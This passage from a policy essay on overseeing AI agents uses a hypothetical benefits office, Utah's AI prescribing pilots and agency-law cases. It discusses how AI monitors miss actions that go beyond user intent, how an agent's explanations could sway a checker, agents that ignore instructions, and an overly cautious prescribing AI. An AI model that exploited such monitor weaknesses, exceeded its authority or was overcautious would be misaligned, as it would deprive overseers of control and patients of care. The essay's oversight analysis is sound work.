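Officers can't read everything an agent does, though. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a trivia question about where US presidents were born. The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check on another task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both, and if the lines didn't alternate, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. The office could similarly show each payslip next to the income figure the agent took from it.

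A better interface may not be enough to give officers real control. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The office should therefore judge a new interface by the errors officers catch with it, not by whether they like it.

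Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the system, see what it does, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They studied one laboratory in detail and don't report what share of errors people caught, so their work is better evidence of how errors get past people than of how often this happens.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an old observation about automation, that operators who rarely do a job themselves lose the skill they need when the machine fails. An officer who only reviews claims may, after two years, be much worse at deciding them. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' self-reports. But its remedy takes little extra work. Each officer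 can decide some claims every month without the agent. If the office picks those claims at random and compares the officers' decisions with the agent's, the same work also measures the agent's accuracy.

### How many refusals one officer can oversee

Managers use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates one person can properly supervise. Management writers in the 1930s often put it at five or six, partly because a supervisor also has to keep track of how the subordinates deal with each other.

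Counting agents works less well than counting people, so it makes more sense to count the decisions that need a person's judgement. One agent can produce 1,500 refusals a month, while 20 agents that sort post might produce nothing an officer needs to see. If each officer reviews 600 files a month, the office needs two and a half officers for its 1,500 refusals, with no allowance for holidays.

Suppose a rule change then raises refusals to 2,400. The agent handles the extra work easily, but the same officers now have a little over nine minutes for each file. Unless someone is monitoring the workload, this happens without anyone deciding that it is acceptable. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers answer them and how many errors they detect. When reviewers reach their limit, the organisation should pause less important agents or add reviewers.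 The benefits office could hold the extra files and keep paying those claimants until an officer is free. The cost would give managers a reason to hire another officer.

People get tired, so hours aren't the only limit. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study involved requests that take seconds to answer, so it doesn't show how many benefit files an officer can read well in a day. The office can find out by comparing the errors its officers catch early and late in their shifts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people breaks and moving them between tasks.

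### How good corrections hide a bad agent

Officers who do their job well can create a different problem. *Minimal Oversight* calls it masking: human corrections keep the results good, so managers don't notice that the agent is bad or getting worse. If the agent gets a share *a* of its decisions right, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, then

share right after review = a + (1 − a) × c.

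In the paper's example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the delivered results are right 90% of the time. The corrections make the agent look 35% more competent than it is.

Suppose the benefits agent wrongly proposes 45 refusals a month. Officers catch 60% of them, so 18 people lose money they should have had. Then the agent gets worse and wrongly proposes 90. The officers notice more odd files, take more care and catch 80%, so 18 people still lose money. Complaints and appeals stay level, although the agent now makes twice as many wrong proposals. If those officers later move to other work and their replacements catch 10%, 81 people a month will lose money.

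The number of corrections officers make is a weak measure of the agent's accuracy, because it also depends on how careful the officers are. If they stop reading, they correct less, and the agent appears to have improved. The blind checks that show how often officers follow wrong recommendations can also measure the agent's accuracy, if the office has saved the agent's original proposals. At £8 a file, checking 100 proposed refusals a month would cost £800. One month's sample would contain about three errors from the old agent or six from the worse one, a difference that could easily be chance. After three months the totals would be about nine and 18, enough to justify a closer look.

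By the same formula, if an agent is correct in 97% of refusals and officers catch 60% of its errors, the office would need to review 56% of refusals to get 98% of them right. To get 99% right, it would need to review 111%, which is impossible, so it would need a better agent or better reviewers. *Minimal Oversight* supports its model with theory and simulations, not records from real offices, and the formula assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

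### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking just as the number of decisions rose sharply. The government had long compared the annual income people reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they reported to the benefits agency. When the figures disagreed, an officer investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. The agency started about 20,000 of these reviews a year. From 2016 an automated system handled most of the review work, and the agency was soon starting about 20,000 reviews a week.

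People now had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes years later. If they didn't, the system averaged their annual income, the method that made the scheme unlawful. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they truthfully reported earning nothing. The scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

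An officer with time to look at the file might have noticed that a person worked only half the year. But more officers wouldn't have helped if managers had told them to accept the averages.

Some members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals did catch the error. From 2017, they ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings and kept running the scheme unchanged until late 2019. The tribunal members could cancel the debt in front of them, but they had no power over the system producing the others. So when officers at the benefits office keep overturning the same kind of refusal, someone must have the duty to find out why and the power to stop the agent.

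### Testing the overseers

The office can test for real control in five ways. None of them is reliable enough to use alone.

| Test | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Officers spend no longer on hard files than on easy ones | An open file that nobody is reading |
| Planted errors | Officers miss errors that they used to catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
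| Override rate | Officers overrule less, but the agent is no more accurate | Whether the officers were right to overrule |
| Access to evidence | Officers decide from the agent's summary | An officer who opens a payslip but doesn't compare it with anything |
| Power to stop the agent | Stopping it takes hours or needs a manager's permission | Whether an officer would recognise a real emergency |

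Time spent is the easiest sign to measure, and it is somewhat informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that counts keystrokes could therefore mark the best reviewers as idle. If managers set a minimum time, some officers will just wait for it to pass.

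Planting errors gives the most direct evidence of whether an officer can catch them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The office could take closed claims that it correctly paid and put them among the files for refusal. An officer who refuses one has missed an error, but no claimant loses money because the claim is already closed. Ten planted files are enough to distinguish officers who catch most errors from those who catch few. An officer who catches 60% of errors has about a 95% chance of catching at least four of the ten, while one who catches 10% has about a 1% chance.

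This test also addresses a weakness in the agent's grant. The agent is not allowed to recommend an outcome, but officers know that it pays straightforward claims itself, so receiving a file already suggests that something is wrong with the claim. If some of the files are fine, officers have less reason to assume there is a problem. Planting too many files would make errors seem more common than they are and keep officers unusually alert, which would inflate the measured catch rate.

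The rate at which a human overrides an agent is weak evidence of real control without a separate measure of how often the agent is wrong. The same is true of the rate at which Utah's physicians agree with prescribing software. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. A system that learned from those approvals to ask less often would make the problem worse.

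An overseer's control depends heavily on access to evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful user could not have made an informed choice. An officer who sees "income exceeds limit" but no payslip has much the same problem.

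To test whether an officer can stop the agent, the office can hold an unannounced drill. It asks an officer to halt the agent, then records how long this takes and how many payments go out in the meantime. The office should also check what happened the last time someone stopped the agent and it turned out to be unnecessary. If that person got into trouble, her colleagues will hesitate to stop the agent themselves.

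Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people change their behaviour to suit whatever their managers measure. The office should use the results to change workloads, screens and training. If it uses them to rank officers for promotion, officers will learn to look for planted files instead of mistakes.

### Letting AI check the AI

In Anthropic's study, an automated check by a second AI system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and worked equally well late in a session. The testers clicking through requests would have added almost nothing to this, since they caught only six of the commands that the check missed, for a combined total of 943.

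The check did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. A system that checks benefit refusals would probably also do worst on the questions of judgement that the office reserves for officers, such as whether a hospital stay excuses a late form.

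The checking system's performance depends on the information it receives. Anthropic gives it the user's requests and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The system performed worse when Anthropic left in those explanations and the results of the agent's actions. The benefits office should likewise give a second model the rules, the documents and the proposed outcome, but not the agent's argument for it.

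An AI reviewer that helps with oversight must also be able to look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written drafts against company accounts, and limited how many lines of the accounts it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

The best use of a second model is probably to pick out the files that officers should review longest. Suppose it flags 80% of the 45 wrongful refusals and, by mistake, 10% of the 1,455 correct ones, or about 180 files in total. Within the same 375 hours, officers could spend 45 minutes on each flagged file and almost 11 minutes on each of the others. If they then catch 85% of the errors in the flagged files and 30% of the errors in the others, they will catch about 33 wrongful refusals instead of 27.

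The gain disappears if both models make the same mistakes. If the second model flags only 20% of the wrongful refusals, and officers hurry through the files it didn't flag, they catch about 18 of them, fewer than they would with no second model. Officers may also start to treat unflagged files as already checked, but under the rule in *Morgan*, nobody has heard a case until an officer considers it. The office should use its planted errors to test the second model and the officers together, because errors that get past both harm claimants.

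## When to widen or withdraw an agent's authority

The benefits office will learn more about its agent every month. If officers check hundreds of payments and find almost nothing wrong, they will ask why they still have to check. If errors rise, somebody will have to take authority back from the agent. Teaching hospitals make similar decisions about how much authority to give each new doctor.

### How junior doctors earn independence

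American medical graduates train as residents, treating patients under senior doctors. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room or watching by video. Under indirect supervision, she is elsewhere but can help at once. Under what the council calls oversight, she reviews the resident's work afterwards. First-year residents start with direct supervision, and senior doctors reduce supervision as residents show competence.

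Residents earn this independence one task at a time. A resident may stitch wounds alone but still need a senior doctor beside her for every lumbar puncture. Her teachers also consider whether she knows when to call for help, because a skilled resident who never asks can be more dangerous than a less skilled one who does.

An office can copy both practices, but it will need more evidence than a hospital does. Hospital supervisors can generalise from a few of a resident's cases because they have watched many other residents learn. A resident who has treated 20 patients with high blood pressure well will probably treat the next one well too, and will probably notice if the case is beyond her. An AI agent can do 50 tasks well and fail at another that looks easier, so its record has to cover more of the work it will be given.

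The comparison with residents also appears in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. These slides, which officials prepared for the state's medical board, mention a "digital residency" as part of one possible way to license medical AI.

### Doctronic's three phases

Utah is already trying a version of this with Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals. The AI asks patients about things like side effects and other drugs, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

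For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts describe the second phase differently from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, reports that the company checks 10% of cases in that phase. The difference matters because the agreement requires ten times as many reviews just after the AI starts sending renewals by itself.

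The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a score the AI has to reach. One of the measures is the share of requests the AI approves, which would rise if the AI became less careful.

A later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements. An AI that physicians would agree with 99% of the time in the long run has an 89% chance of meeting that mark, and one at 97% has a 13% chance, so the test distinguishes the two fairly well. But it counts every disagreement equally, whether the physician wanted a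 recent blood test or thought the drug might kill the patient.

The state has since amended Doctronic's terms. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the AI office approves the move. This is closer to how hospitals treat residents. But a renewal that a physician rejects is never filled, so an AI with many rejections would still reach 250, only later. The approval therefore has to depend on the AI's results as well as the count.

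### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations to be overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to advance. That is a good reason for the independent review the state has since begun, though it doesn't mean the physicians were careless.

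When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI because the second review could only raise the approval rate. A second physician might have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted, but those cases were not reviewed again.

Physicians disagree with each other, so 91% agreement might be as good as anyone could expect. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. The AI office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish this comparison, which is more useful than an agreement rate alone. For a fair comparison, two physicians should decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer or each other's.

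Even then, the physicians and the AI might be missing the same facts, because the physicians judged the renewals on information that the AI had gathered. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the system checks a record of which medicines pharmacies have dispensed, which contains much less than a patient's full medical record. If a hospital has just diagnosed kidney disease and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend the usual drug and the physician may agree, and the case would count as a success. The American College of Physicians has objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and this seems right.

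Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to the overly cautious decisions. But the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time, while a wrong renewal can cause a serious bleed, so a good system should make more unnecessary escalations than wrong renewals. Tuning would also give the next patients a somewhat different system from the one the physicians had checked.

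### The medical board asks Utah to stop

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without it may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

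The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. The AI office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, from about the same time, adds that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the AI office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

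This answers the question reasonably well for the first phase, assuming the physicians read the files, but much less well for the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that in pilots like this, human review becomes occasional once the early cases are over. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy, raises another problem in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Even if the AI renewed every prescription correctly, a patient could miss a check-up at which a doctor would have found another health problem. Comparing the AI's decisions with a physician's would not reveal this.

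The state narrowed the AI's authority in response to some of the criticism. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the state has since taken it and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, off the list. For certain blood thinners, the office proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and report any to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. Patients on most other drugs could continue as before.

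Suspending the whole pilot would have been simpler, but it would also have stopped the low-risk renewals. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and without the renewals some of them might stop taking their medicine.

The pilot was still in its first phase when the five-month results came out. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it could continue only if the AI office extended it.

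### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In the same month, Utah approved Nolla Health's AI, which can write a first prescription. It diagnoses mild acne and chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

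Nolla's AI has more discretion than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the treatment, yet it needs fewer patients to advance. The lower threshold is defensible if the office considers the other components of authority. A poor choice of acne cream will usually cause sore skin at worst, and the patient can stop using it, whereas Doctronic's list includes drugs that prevent strokes. But Nolla's AI can also mistake another condition for acne, an error Doctronic's can't make, so its reviewers should check the diagnosis as well as the cream.

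Utah also seems to have learned from the first agreement. Under Doctronic's terms of service, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the May memorandum required it to remove this term. The state's agreement with Nolla forbids such terms from the start. Nolla's 12 months also begin only when its AI is available to customers, whereas Doctronic's began when the parties signed, and about a quarter of them had passed before its system went live in January.

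### What 250 patients can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 patients' renewals and find no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because an AI that fails once in 500 cases will often get through 250 without failing. If a share p of cases end in serious failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

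This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a spotless record would be less than 5%.

| Cases without a serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 24 |

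The real rate may be far lower than the bound, but the record can't show that. A single serious failure in the first 250 cases would raise the bound to 1.9%.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the bound becomes 5/n, or 2% for 250 patients. It also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful if n counts prescriptions rather than patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that lots of people come back almost immediately for a second prescription and sometimes a third. Three renewals for one patient with an undisclosed kidney problem are closer to one test than to three.

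The largest problem is that 250 is a total across drugs. Doctronic began with 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would average 1.3 per drug. Even if each prescription were equally likely to be for any of the drugs, a particular drug would have a 27% chance of not appearing, and about 51 of the 191 would be missing. Far more people take common blood pressure pills than rarer drugs, so the actual number missing would be higher. The AI could therefore have a perfect record without ever having renewed a drug it handles badly.

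Counting each group separately helps a lot, because each group then needs as much evidence as the whole list did under the original terms. The benefit still depends on what is in each group. Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two much stronger blood thinners. If the groups follow those classes, a run of successful aspirin renewals could earn the AI more freedom with the other two.

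### How often a 5% sample catches a rare error

Under Doctronic's original terms, physicians review monthly samples of the AI's renewals after the first 1,250 patients. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and one renewal each month is dangerously wrong. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it. Over a year, the chance that physicians review at least one of the 12 dangerous renewals is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If they recognise 60% of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance of catching at least one in a year falls to 31%. With a 10% sample and reviewers who recognise every dangerous renewal they see, it would be 72%.

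Physicians can make better use of the same number of reviews by concentrating them on the drugs most likely to cause serious harm. If 30 of the 1,000 renewals are for strong blood thinners, a random sample of 50 will contain one or two of them on average. The physicians could instead review all 30 and use the other 20 reviews on the remaining 970 renewals, though they would then know less about those 970.

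They can also use reports from outside the sample. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and pass it to a physician if something looks wrong, and patients can complain to the state. Such reporting will miss harms that look like the natural course of an illness, but it costs little and covers every renewal.

### When the benefits agent could do more

The benefits agent pays straightforward claims and leaves refusals to officers. If the law allows it, the office will most likely next let the agent refuse claims when the claimant's savings exceed the limit. The Singapore Consensus would let an organisation relax its approvals for a proven agent, but the office has to decide what counts as proof.

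To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of these refusals would be wrong, the office could run blind checks on 600 such cases and require that the agent make no mistakes. At the 3% error rate assumed earlier for refusals, the agent would make about 18 mistakes, so it would clearly fail.

A much better agent, wrong only once in 1,000 cases, might also fail, because it has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600. The office could be fairer without lowering its standard by checking 950 cases and allowing one mistake. This agent would pass that test about 75% of the time. The extra 350 checks would cost £2,800.

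Running the agent on 5,000 closed claims without a mistake would put the upper bound on its error rate at 0.06%, but that figure is reliable only if the old decisions were correct. If officers used to misread the savings of people who hold money for a relative, an agent that makes the same mistake will appear to be correct. Old claims also can't show how people will behave once they know that software is reading their forms. The office should use closed claims to decide whether a trial is worth running. It should then test the agent on live claims, with officers still making the decisions, before deciding whether to give it the power.

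It should also widen the agent's power in small steps. The agent could start with people who have a single bank account and whose own form matches the official record, because there are the fewest ways to get these cases wrong. A good record on those cases would not entitle it to handle joint accounts.

### Taking authority back

The restaurant owner can revoke her manager's authority to buy food even if his contract has 18 months left, but he may then be able to sue her for damages. Similarly, if an office has promised to pay a vendor for 10,000 claims a month for three years, its managers may hesitate to switch off the vendor's agent because the office will have to pay anyway. The contract should let the office suspend the agent without a penalty.

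Either Utah's AI office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in taking part. A doctor has much more protection, because a state normally has to give reasons and a hearing before it takes away her licence. It would be unfair to end her career on a suspicion. Software has no career to lose, so an office can withdraw an agent's authority on fairly weak evidence, as long as somebody looks after the people who were relying on the agent.

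Revoking an agent's authority depends on somebody deciding to act, and people put off awkward decisions, especially about a project they championed. With an expiry date, the authority lapses unless somebody decides to renew it. Utah expects a company seeking an extension to justify it in a report by the end of the eleventh month. The benefits agent's grant expires after three months, so four times a year the named official can review the evidence and decline to renew it.

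Between those dates, the office needs triggers for returning to closer review. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, does not specify any event that would return the AI from sampling to full review, although the AI office can prescribe further safeguards. It would be better to agree on the triggers before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

One trigger should be a single grave failure, such as paying a claimant's money into a stranger's account. Another should be the number of errors in the monthly sample. At the error and catch rates assumed earlier, officers will find one or two among the 400 ordinary payments they check. If the office acts whenever they find four or more, chance alone would trigger action about once every 17 months. If the error rate tripled, there would be a 63% chance of reaching that threshold in the first month and an 86% chance within two.

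False alarms are tolerable if the first response is cheap. The office can check 2,000 payments for £16,000 before deciding whether to go back to approving every payment, at £68,000 a month. Officers would find about 22 errors if the error rate had tripled and about seven if it hadn't, and the errors might reveal the cause.

The office should also tighten review if its officers start missing planted errors, even when the agent's own numbers look fine, because human review can hide a decline in the agent's performance. A new payslip format or a sudden change in who is applying would also justify tighter review, because the agent's record comes from different cases.

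### Whether a track record survives an update

A change in the agent itself is the most likely reason for its record to stop applying. Doctronic's agreement lets the company feed clinical results back into the AI's training and regularly update its safety settings. The state must approve in writing any changes to the company's written proposal, but the agreement doesn't specify whether a retrained model counts as such a change, and no clause restarts the count of reviewed patients.

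Suppose the first 125 patients dealt with one version of an agent and the next 125 with another. If neither version failed, the combined record of 250 cases would suggest an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. But only 125 of those cases involved the current version, so its upper bound is 2.4%. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to a tool after its adoption, even though those changes would have received much closer scrutiny when it was first adopted.

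In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that when an update makes a "material" change to an AI system, an American public agency should have to give notice, explain the expected effect and update a public file on the system. Minor updates would only go into a change log. Caputo reasons that agencies must follow a set procedure to amend a rule, and that an update that changes who gets a benefit amends the rule in practice, even if the wording stays the same.

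Caputo suggests four signs that a change to a system is material: it alters how many people the system approves, alters the factors that drive its decisions, affects some groups differently from others, or replaces the system's basic structure. A change in the factors matters even if the approval rate stays the same. If a disability system switches from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, claimants need to know because they should send different documents.

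The proposal does not specify the thresholds, so an agency that wants to avoid the extra work could set them too high. Relying on the approval rate alone would also be a mistake, because a new version can refuse the same number of people as the old one but refuse different people.

The benefits office can check for this quite cheaply by running both versions on the same 5,000 closed claims and reviewing only the cases where they disagree. Suppose there are 50. Officers decide those cases again without knowing which version made which decision, which takes 12.5 hours and costs £400. If the new version is right in 40 of them and the old one in ten, the new version is better overall. But if all ten of its new mistakes involve people with two jobs, the office has found a material change that the average would not show.

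This test also helps determine whether the record still applies after an update. When a nurse who has processed hospital admissions reliably for ten years takes a course, her manager doesn't start supervising her as a beginner, because she is still careful and honest and still remembers the unusual cases. A software update may likewise add to what was already there, but it may also replace everything except the name. Two models from the same vendor can differ more than two nurses do, and the vendor's assurance that the new one is better on average is little evidence of how well it handles payslips.

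People's track records don't always carry over to new tasks either. A surgeon with a good 20-year record will often have a colleague watch her first few operations with a new technique. Her record doesn't show that she can perform the new technique, but it does show that she is careful and knows anatomy, so she needs only a few supervised operations, not several years of them.

An agent's record should likewise carry over only to the extent that the office can show that the new version behaves like the old one. If the two versions disagree on two claims in 5,000 and the new one is right about both, the office can reasonably keep most of the old record for ordinary claims, but less of it for rare claims that the 5,000 may not include. If they disagree on 500, the office should treat the new version as a different agent and not carry the record over.

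The benefits agent's grant of authority ends whenever the model, its instructions or the benefit rules change. This rule is strict, but the work needed for a new grant can depend on what changed.

| Change | What the office does before renewing the grant |
|---|---|
| A spelling correction in the instructions | Logs it and runs a short test |
| New wording about which documents count as proof of income | Compares both versions on closed claims, and reviews a larger sample for a month |
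| A vendor's update to the same model | Does the same, and returns to full review of any type of claim where the versions often disagree |
| A different model | Starts again with prior approval, for each type of claim |
| A new savings limit | Tests cases on both sides of the new limit, then reviews those payments closely for a month |

None of this works if the vendor changes the model without telling the office. The contract should require notice and let the office keep the old version running while it tests the new one. To check for unannounced changes, the office can also give the agent the same 200 closed claims every night and compare its decisions with the previous night's. Some decisions may vary by chance, so the office should first measure how many vary when nothing has changed. If one or two normally vary but 15 change one night, the office should suspend the agent's authority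 to pay claims and ask the vendor what happened.

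## What to do when an agent acts outside its authority

Switching off the agent prevents further damage, but the office still has to deal with what the agent has already done. Suppose an officer finds on Monday that, over the weekend, the benefits agent refused a man's claim and paid a woman £150 more than her usual award. The agent wasn't authorised to do either. The office can ratify an unauthorised act, adopting it as if the agent had had authority all along, or repudiate it by telling the people affected that the office doesn't accept it.

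The office should first stop the act, then preserve the record, then find out who relied on what the agent did, and only then decide whether to ratify or repudiate it. If it decides too early, it may ratify an act it doesn't understand, or repudiate one and let down people who reasonably trusted it.

### Stop, save the record and ask who relied on it

To stop the agent, the officer should cut off its access and any sub-agent's access to the payment and letter systems, and hold any payments and letters waiting to go out. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may have just ignored another instruction. She also shouldn't restart it or clear its memory, since that could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

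She should then save the agent's instructions, the model version, the documents it read and the commands it sent. The payment and letter systems keep their own records, which are more reliable than the agent's explanation. The file should also show whether a human took part in the decision, because the legal outcome may depend on that.

Next she needs to know what people did because of the agent's act. The woman may have spent the £150, and the man may have told his landlord that he is moving out. She should immediately tell anyone who could still act on the mistake. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a person can be liable to outsiders who suffer a loss because they wrongly believed somebody was acting for her. This applies if she carelessly caused the belief, or knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

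### Why private instructions may not protect the principal

An organisation can repudiate an act only if it isn't bound by it. Suppose the restaurant owner replaces her manager with a purchasing agent and limits it to £2,000 an order. The agent orders £3,000 of fish through the restaurant's usual account. The supplier doesn't know about the limit, and the owner has paid for several orders of that size before. She may have to pay for this one too, because of apparent authority.

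Apparent authority has to come from the principal's own words or conduct, here the account and the earlier payments. The agent can't create it by claiming to have permission. If a stranger's chatbot emailed the supplier and said it was buying for the restaurant, the owner would normally owe nothing.

The supplier had no way to know about the owner's private £2,000 limit. The law firm Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) describes the same rule in Australia, where internal limits are irrelevant unless the principal communicates them to outsiders. The owner can therefore easily protect herself by telling her suppliers about the limit, because a supplier who knows about it can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend more.

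The previous Restatement of American agency law included a catch-all called inherent agency power, which could bind a principal even without actual or apparent authority. The current Restatement dropped it. DeMott warns in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* that the doctrine risked making principals liable to outsiders who had notice that the agent lacked authority.

Even if an agent trades without revealing that it acts for anyone, the principal can't rely on secret limits on the agent's authority that are tighter than an outsider would have expected had they known about the principal.

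Courts developed these rules for human agents, and they may hesitate to say that a program has apparent authority. But they can reach a similar result by treating the program's message as the company's own.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

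In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

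The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, though lawyers often discuss the case alongside agency law. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, without asking what authority it had, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

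The legal ground matters because negligence requires carelessness. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability in negligence for a rare mistake, but its care would be irrelevant under apparent authority. A secret rule against the chatbot discussing refunds wouldn't have helped Air Canada on either ground, since Moffatt couldn't have known about it.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The result is still sensible, because the airline, not the grieving customer, chose the chatbot and could correct it.

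A claimant misled by a public office may have less legal protection than a misled airline passenger. In Office of Personnel Management v Richmond (1990), a retired US Navy welder on a disability pension asked a Navy adviser how much he could earn. He relied on the adviser's outdated answer, took on extra work and lost six months of his pension. The US Supreme Court held that bad advice couldn't entitle him to money that the statute didn't allow. The benefits office therefore shouldn't assume that a court will protect claimants who trusted its agent. It should have its own policy for compensating them, as far as its statute permits.

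### What the principal must do to ratify

If the restaurant owner isn't already bound by the order, she can choose whether to adopt, or "ratify", it. Ratification is retroactive, so if she ratifies Monday's order on Friday, the contract dates from Monday.

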